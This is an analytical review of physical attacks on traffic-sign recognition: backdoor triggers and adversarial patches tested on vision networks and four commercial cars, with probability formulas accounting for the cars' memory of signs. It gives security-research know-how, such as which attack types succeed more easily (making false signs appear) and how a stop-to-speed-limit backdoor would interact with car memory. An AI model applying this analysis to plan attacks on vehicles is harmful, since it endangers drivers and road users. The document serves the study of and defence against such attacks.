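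But these experiments also differ in the size of the trigger, the type of network and the subject of the pictures. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to show the same photographs to two networks that differ only in how much the trigger varied during training. Li and colleagues did this when they tested the effect of shifting a trigger, but they used only a few printed pictures.

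The small samples also limit how much the success rates can tell us. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that it works on n independent photographs in a row is pⁿ. The lowest success rate for which this chance is still at least 5% is:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For the single successful photograph of a stop sign, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate is 5%, so the true rate could be almost anything. The limit is about 90% when all 30 of 30 photographs succeed, and about 97% for 104 of 104. These limits are too high when several photographs show the same sign in the same light, because those photographs are likely to succeed or fail together.

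The teams that designed the attacks also ran the tests, choosing the trigger, the lighting and the camera's position. This is a problem mainly for estimating how often an attack would work on a road, where the attacker can't control the weather or the car's camera. It matters less for judging whether an attack is possible, since a real attacker would also practise and pick favourable conditions.

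The evidence therefore shows that physical objects, and not only edits to image files, can trigger backdoors. It does not provide a reliable success rate for real signs, or a general rule for how much less often a trigger works in front of a camera than in an edited image. The table compares the main tests, including Wang and colleagues' test with a real flower.

| Study | Model and training data | Trigger | Photographs and distance | Success on image files | Success on photographs |
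|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, American signs | Yellow square or sticky note | 1 photograph of 1 sign, distance not given | 90.3% | 1 out of 1 |
| Yao and colleagues | Sign classifier, GTSRB then LISA | Computed square | None with the trigger | 100% | Not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues | Sign classifier, own photographs | Model car, with a printed sheet in view | Numbers and distance not given | 93–99% on other subjects | 100% |
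| Zhang and colleagues, fixed patterns | YOLOv5, everyday objects | Four flat patterns | 100 frames per range, 1–5 m | Average precision cut from about 34 to 2.1 or 8.5 | 27–52% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, real object | YOLOv5, everyday objects | Basketball | 100 frames per range, 1–5 m | Not given | 75–76% on average |
| *FIGhost* | Two detectors and two vision-language models, GTSRB or TSRD | Fluorescent heart | 104 photographs, 5 m | Not in the main results | 94–100% |
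| Xu and colleagues | Sign classifier, GTSRB | Sign tilted by 16 degrees | Number and distance not given | 99.97% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Classifier, dog pictures | Red flower | 100 photographs | Not compared here | 65% or 89%, depending on the poisoning rate |
| Wenger and colleagues | Three face recognition networks, ten people | Seven worn objects | About 240 photographs per object, distance not given | Similar to real objects for sunglasses and bandana | 81–100% for six objects, 58–85% for earrings |

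## What does success on single images mean for a car driving past a sign?

An attack success rate on GTSRB is an average over single images, but a car sees each sign many times as it approaches. In the earlier example, the trigger failed on 280 of 12,180 test images, which show 406 signs. If a car needs just one correct image to recognise a sign, it will misread the sign only when the trigger works in every image of it. If ten signs account for all the failures, the car would misread the other 396, or 97.5% of the signs. If each failure is on a different sign, it would misread only 126, or 31%.

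The main evidence on how cars handle repeated views of a sign comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The study tested adversarial patches, not backdoors, so we can infer little about backdoors from its success rates. Its findings on how cars keep signs in memory are more useful, because they concern what a car does after its software reads a sign, whatever caused that reading.

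### Three published attacks on four cars

The team drove four car models sold in the United States past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already hidden real signs from networks the attackers had no access to. In this kind of attack, the attacker computes the patch on a substitute network and hopes it also fools the target. The team used two substitutes, the one-stage detector YOLOv5 and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN.

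One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The team tested each pair with three attacks and two substitute networks, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign had to appear on the display at some point before the car passed it, and a speed limit had to appear as the car passed, because all three cars that recognised limits displayed them only then. Without a patch, the cars displayed the right sign every time.

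Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks. Both successes hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign, and no attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. FTE failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car with it.

The three runs of each combination always gave the same result, so the 90 runs provide little more information than 30 would have. If the 30 combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 1% to 22%. That interval is wide, but its upper end is still far below 51.6%.

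The test conditions may have favoured the cars. The team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sunshine. At that speed a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 mph, so it has more chances to detect the sign. The team also rebuilt the attacks themselves, and a patch that differs from the original may work less well.

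Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate seems high because they count all sales of five brands, including a decoy they listed to keep the tested cars anonymous, and assume that every model of a brand uses the same system.

The press release from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, stresses that cheap stickers can confuse cars on the road. That is true of one car and its stop sign, but the release leaves out the 28 combinations that failed.

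### What the cars remember

The low success rate led the team to look at what happens after a car detects a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

Three of the four car models retained the sign for at least 60 seconds in every run. The car that recognised stop signs kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the sign's location. For speed limits, the display stayed blank during the wait and showed the limit once the car had passed that location. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. These cars had apparently stored the sign's position along with its type, which the team calls spatial memorisation.

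This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to hide a sign. A patch could hide the sign for most of the approach and still fail because the car recognized it for one second. Even less time may be enough, since one second was the shortest the team tried.

But memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures. The fourth car cleared the stop sign from its memory within 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were on a car with a long memory. The scoring may have contributed, because an attack counted as failed if the car displayed the stop sign even briefly before reaching it. Also, many of the patches probably didn't fool the cars' networks, which the attackers had never seen.

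### From image rates to the chance of misreading a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned the effect of memory into two formulas. Suppose a car can detect a sign from a distance d, travels at speed v, and needs to see the sign for a time t to memorise it. It covers a distance of v × t in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v × t)

segments, each long enough for the car to memorise what it sees. Let fⱼ be the attack's success rate on the images from segment j. The formulas treat this rate as the probability that the attack succeeds in the whole segment.

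To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed in every segment, because the car will remember the sign if it detects it in any of them. If the segments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An attack that makes a false sign appear only has to succeed once. It fails overall only if it fails in every segment, so

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

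The average success rate can be misleading. In an extreme case, an attack might never work in the first of two segments and always work in the second. Its average success rate would be 50%, but it would always fail if the goal were to hide a sign and always succeed if the goal were to create a false one.

A sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds, so a car that needs one second would have at least two to five segments. The table gives results for five segments with equal success rates. The 97.7% in the last row is the attack success rate from the GTSRB example.

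| Success rate in each segment | Hiding a sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | over 99.99% |
| 97.7% | 89.0% | over 99.99% |

An attacker who wants to hide a sign in 90% of approaches would need a success rate of 97.9% in each of the five segments. By contrast, an attacker who wants to create a false sign would succeed in about 40% of approaches with a success rate of only 10% in each segment.

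### Scoring the older attacks again

Researchers usually measure success over fixed ranges of distance, which need not match the memory segments. If there are n ranges of equal length, each contains m/n segments on average, so the formula for hiding becomes:

P(sign stays hidden) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

The team printed the three patches and measured them outdoors on stop signs at up to 30 metres. This time, they tested each patch on the network its inventors had designed it for, which gives the attacker the best chance. They then averaged the formula's results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

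| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| **Average** | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| **With memory** | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly from far away but usually fails within 15 metres. FTE works best close to the sign and has a gap in the middle of the approach. Both attacks have an average success rate of around 50%, and with either one the car would probably detect the sign at some point.

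Of these two failed attacks, RP2 is the more dangerous to a driver. FTE almost always fails once the car is within 20 metres, while RP2 still hides the sign in most images until the car is about 15 metres away. A car at 30 mph needs about 11 metres to stop with hard braking of 8 m/s², or about 18 metres if the brakes come on half a second late. With that delay, a car that first detects a stop sign at 15 metres would run past it, but the formula would still count the attack as a failure. The low scores for hiding attacks therefore understate the danger from attacks that work at a distance.

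The same patches did worse on six detectors they weren't designed for, with an average success rate of 39.1% over single images and 12.6% after allowing for memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues see this as consistent with the 6.67% they measured in real cars. But that figure comes from only two successes in 30 combinations, so it would also be consistent with a wide range of other predictions.

Memory also changes which kind of attack looks stronger. A second version of SIB creates a false stop sign instead of hiding a real one. On its own network, this version succeeded in 29.1% of images, a third of the hiding version's rate. With memory, its score rises to 87.6%, almost twice that of the hiding version. RP2 can also create false signs. A refinement meant to make it work at more distances raised its average from 67.6% to 82.8%. With memory, the score was already 98.2% without the refinement,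 so the refinement could add very little.

### False signs in later tests

The commercial tests covered only attacks that hide signs. The lead author said in UC Irvine's release that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected", so that remark is based on the memory experiment and the formulas.

Ma and colleagues, including two members of the same team, later tested logo-like false signs on two commercial cars. They drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario, with the picture straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The cars showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the passes. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure it no longer retained the previous sign, so that one success wouldn't be counted several times.

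This fits the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones. But the pictures were also better than the older patches at fooling unfamiliar networks, which confounds the comparison. On single images, the pictures' success rate averaged 82.7% across eight detectors, compared with 17.0% for SIB's false stop sign. The studies also used different cars, and no independent team appears to have published a repeat of the hiding tests.

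One success is not always enough, because a false sign can reach the display without changing how the car drives. When Ma and colleagues ran tests in a driving simulator, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, but SIB's never did. They explain that the car detected SIB's picture only at short range, too late to affect its decision.

Work on infrared light suggests that some attacks might succeed in every segment of the approach. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. If an attack works in every image, remembering earlier readings doesn't protect the car, because none of them are correct. But 100% is the best result reported, and the car would still recognise the sign if the attack failed over even one range of distances.

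### Are the segments independent?

Both formulas assume that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. This is doubtful, because a sticker will tend to either work or fail throughout the approach, depending on conditions such as whether it has faded or reflects the sun at a bad angle.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of the images in good light and 10% in bad light, and each kind of light occurs half the time. The success rate in every segment is then 50% overall. With five segments, independence would give 3.1% for hiding a sign and 96.9% for creating one. Working out the two kinds of light separately and averaging them gives different results:

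hiding: (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 ≈ 29.5%

appearing: 1 − (0.1⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 2 ≈ 70.5%

If the attack always succeeded in all segments or in none, both figures would be 50%, the same as the rate for single images. Shared conditions therefore make hiding easier than the formula predicts and creating a false sign harder. With equal rates, hiding can still never be easier than creating a false sign, because an attack that succeeds in every segment has also succeeded in at least one.

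The commercial tests give some reason to expect strong dependence between segments of the same approach. In each of the 30 combinations, all three runs succeeded or all three failed. This evidence is indirect, because the team repeated whole runs under nearly the same conditions. But it suggests that the outcome depended mostly on the patch and the car, which stay the same throughout an approach, and much less on chance.

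The memory time t is another weak point, because the experiment showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach has 2.2 segments if t is one second and about 45 if t is 0.05 seconds. If an attack has a 90% success rate in each segment, its chance of hiding the sign is 79% with the longer t and less than 1% with the shorter one. The assumption that segments are independent is also least plausible when they are this short, because each would be a single frame that looks almost the same as the one before, as in a GTSRB track.

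The scores with memory are therefore more reliable for comparing attacks than for estimating how often a particular car would miss a sign.

### A backdoor that turns a stop sign into a speed limit

The low success rate in the commercial tests had two possible causes. An adversarial patch computed on a substitute network may not affect the car's own network, and a car that reads the sign correctly for a moment may keep that reading in memory. The first cause does not apply to a backdoor if the car's network learned the trigger in training. The second still applies, because the car's memory works the same way for both attacks.

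In the usual example from BadNets, a sticker makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit. This attack hides one sign and creates another in the same place, so neither formula describes it fully. Suppose the network reads the sign as either a stop sign or a speed limit in each of five independent segments, and the trigger works with probability p in each:

P(only the speed limit is read) = p⁵

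P(only the stop sign is read) = (1 − p)⁵

In all other cases, the car gets both readings during the approach. If p is 90%, it reads only the speed limit in 59% of approaches and gets both readings in the other 41%. If p is 50%, it gets both in 93.8%.

The reading the car keeps depends on a rule that the formulas do not specify. The table shows how often the car would keep the speed limit reading under four simple rules. The last column is for a sticker that is hard to see from far away, with success rates of 10%, 50%, 90%, 90% and 90% as the car gets closer, or 66% on average. The table's results are calculations, and nobody seems to have published which rule any car follows.

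| Rule for conflicting readings | 50% in each segment | 90% in each segment | Rising from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first reading | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Keep the latest reading | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Keep the most frequent reading | 50% | 99.1% | 86.4% |
| Keep the stop sign if it was ever read | 3.1% | 59.0% | 3.6% |

For the sticker in the last column, the car's rule for choosing between readings matters more than the average success rate. The car reads the stop sign correctly from far away, before the sticker is clear enough to set off the backdoor. The attack usually fails if the car keeps that first reading and usually works if newer readings replace older ones.

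A car could also reasonably keep both signs, because a single pole often carries two. The tested car that recognised both stop signs and speed limits displayed stop signs before passing them and speed limits only while passing. If it stored both readings, the driver might see a correct stop sign during the approach and a false speed limit afterwards.

Two of the four cars did not recognise stop signs at all. On such a car, the attack only has to make the software report a false speed limit, because there is no stop sign detection to suppress. If the software can mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign, success on a single image may be enough, so even a mediocre trigger could work.

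A backdoor has a further advantage if the car waits for several matching readings before it stores a sign, because the backdoor's wrong readings all give the attacker's chosen class, while those caused by other attacks can vary. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested a 30 cm infrared display in front of a real stop sign. The most common wrong label was often "no vehicles", but in some tests it was "keep right" or a 30 km/h limit. A mixture of labels like this could hide the stop sign without making the car store a false one, because no single wrong label would appear often enough.

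Researchers could test how a car handles conflicting readings without using a backdoor or a patch. They could show a parked car an ordinary stop sign for a second, replace it with a speed limit sign in the same place, and then drive past. Wang, Xie and colleagues hid the sign in their memory test but did not put a different one in its place.
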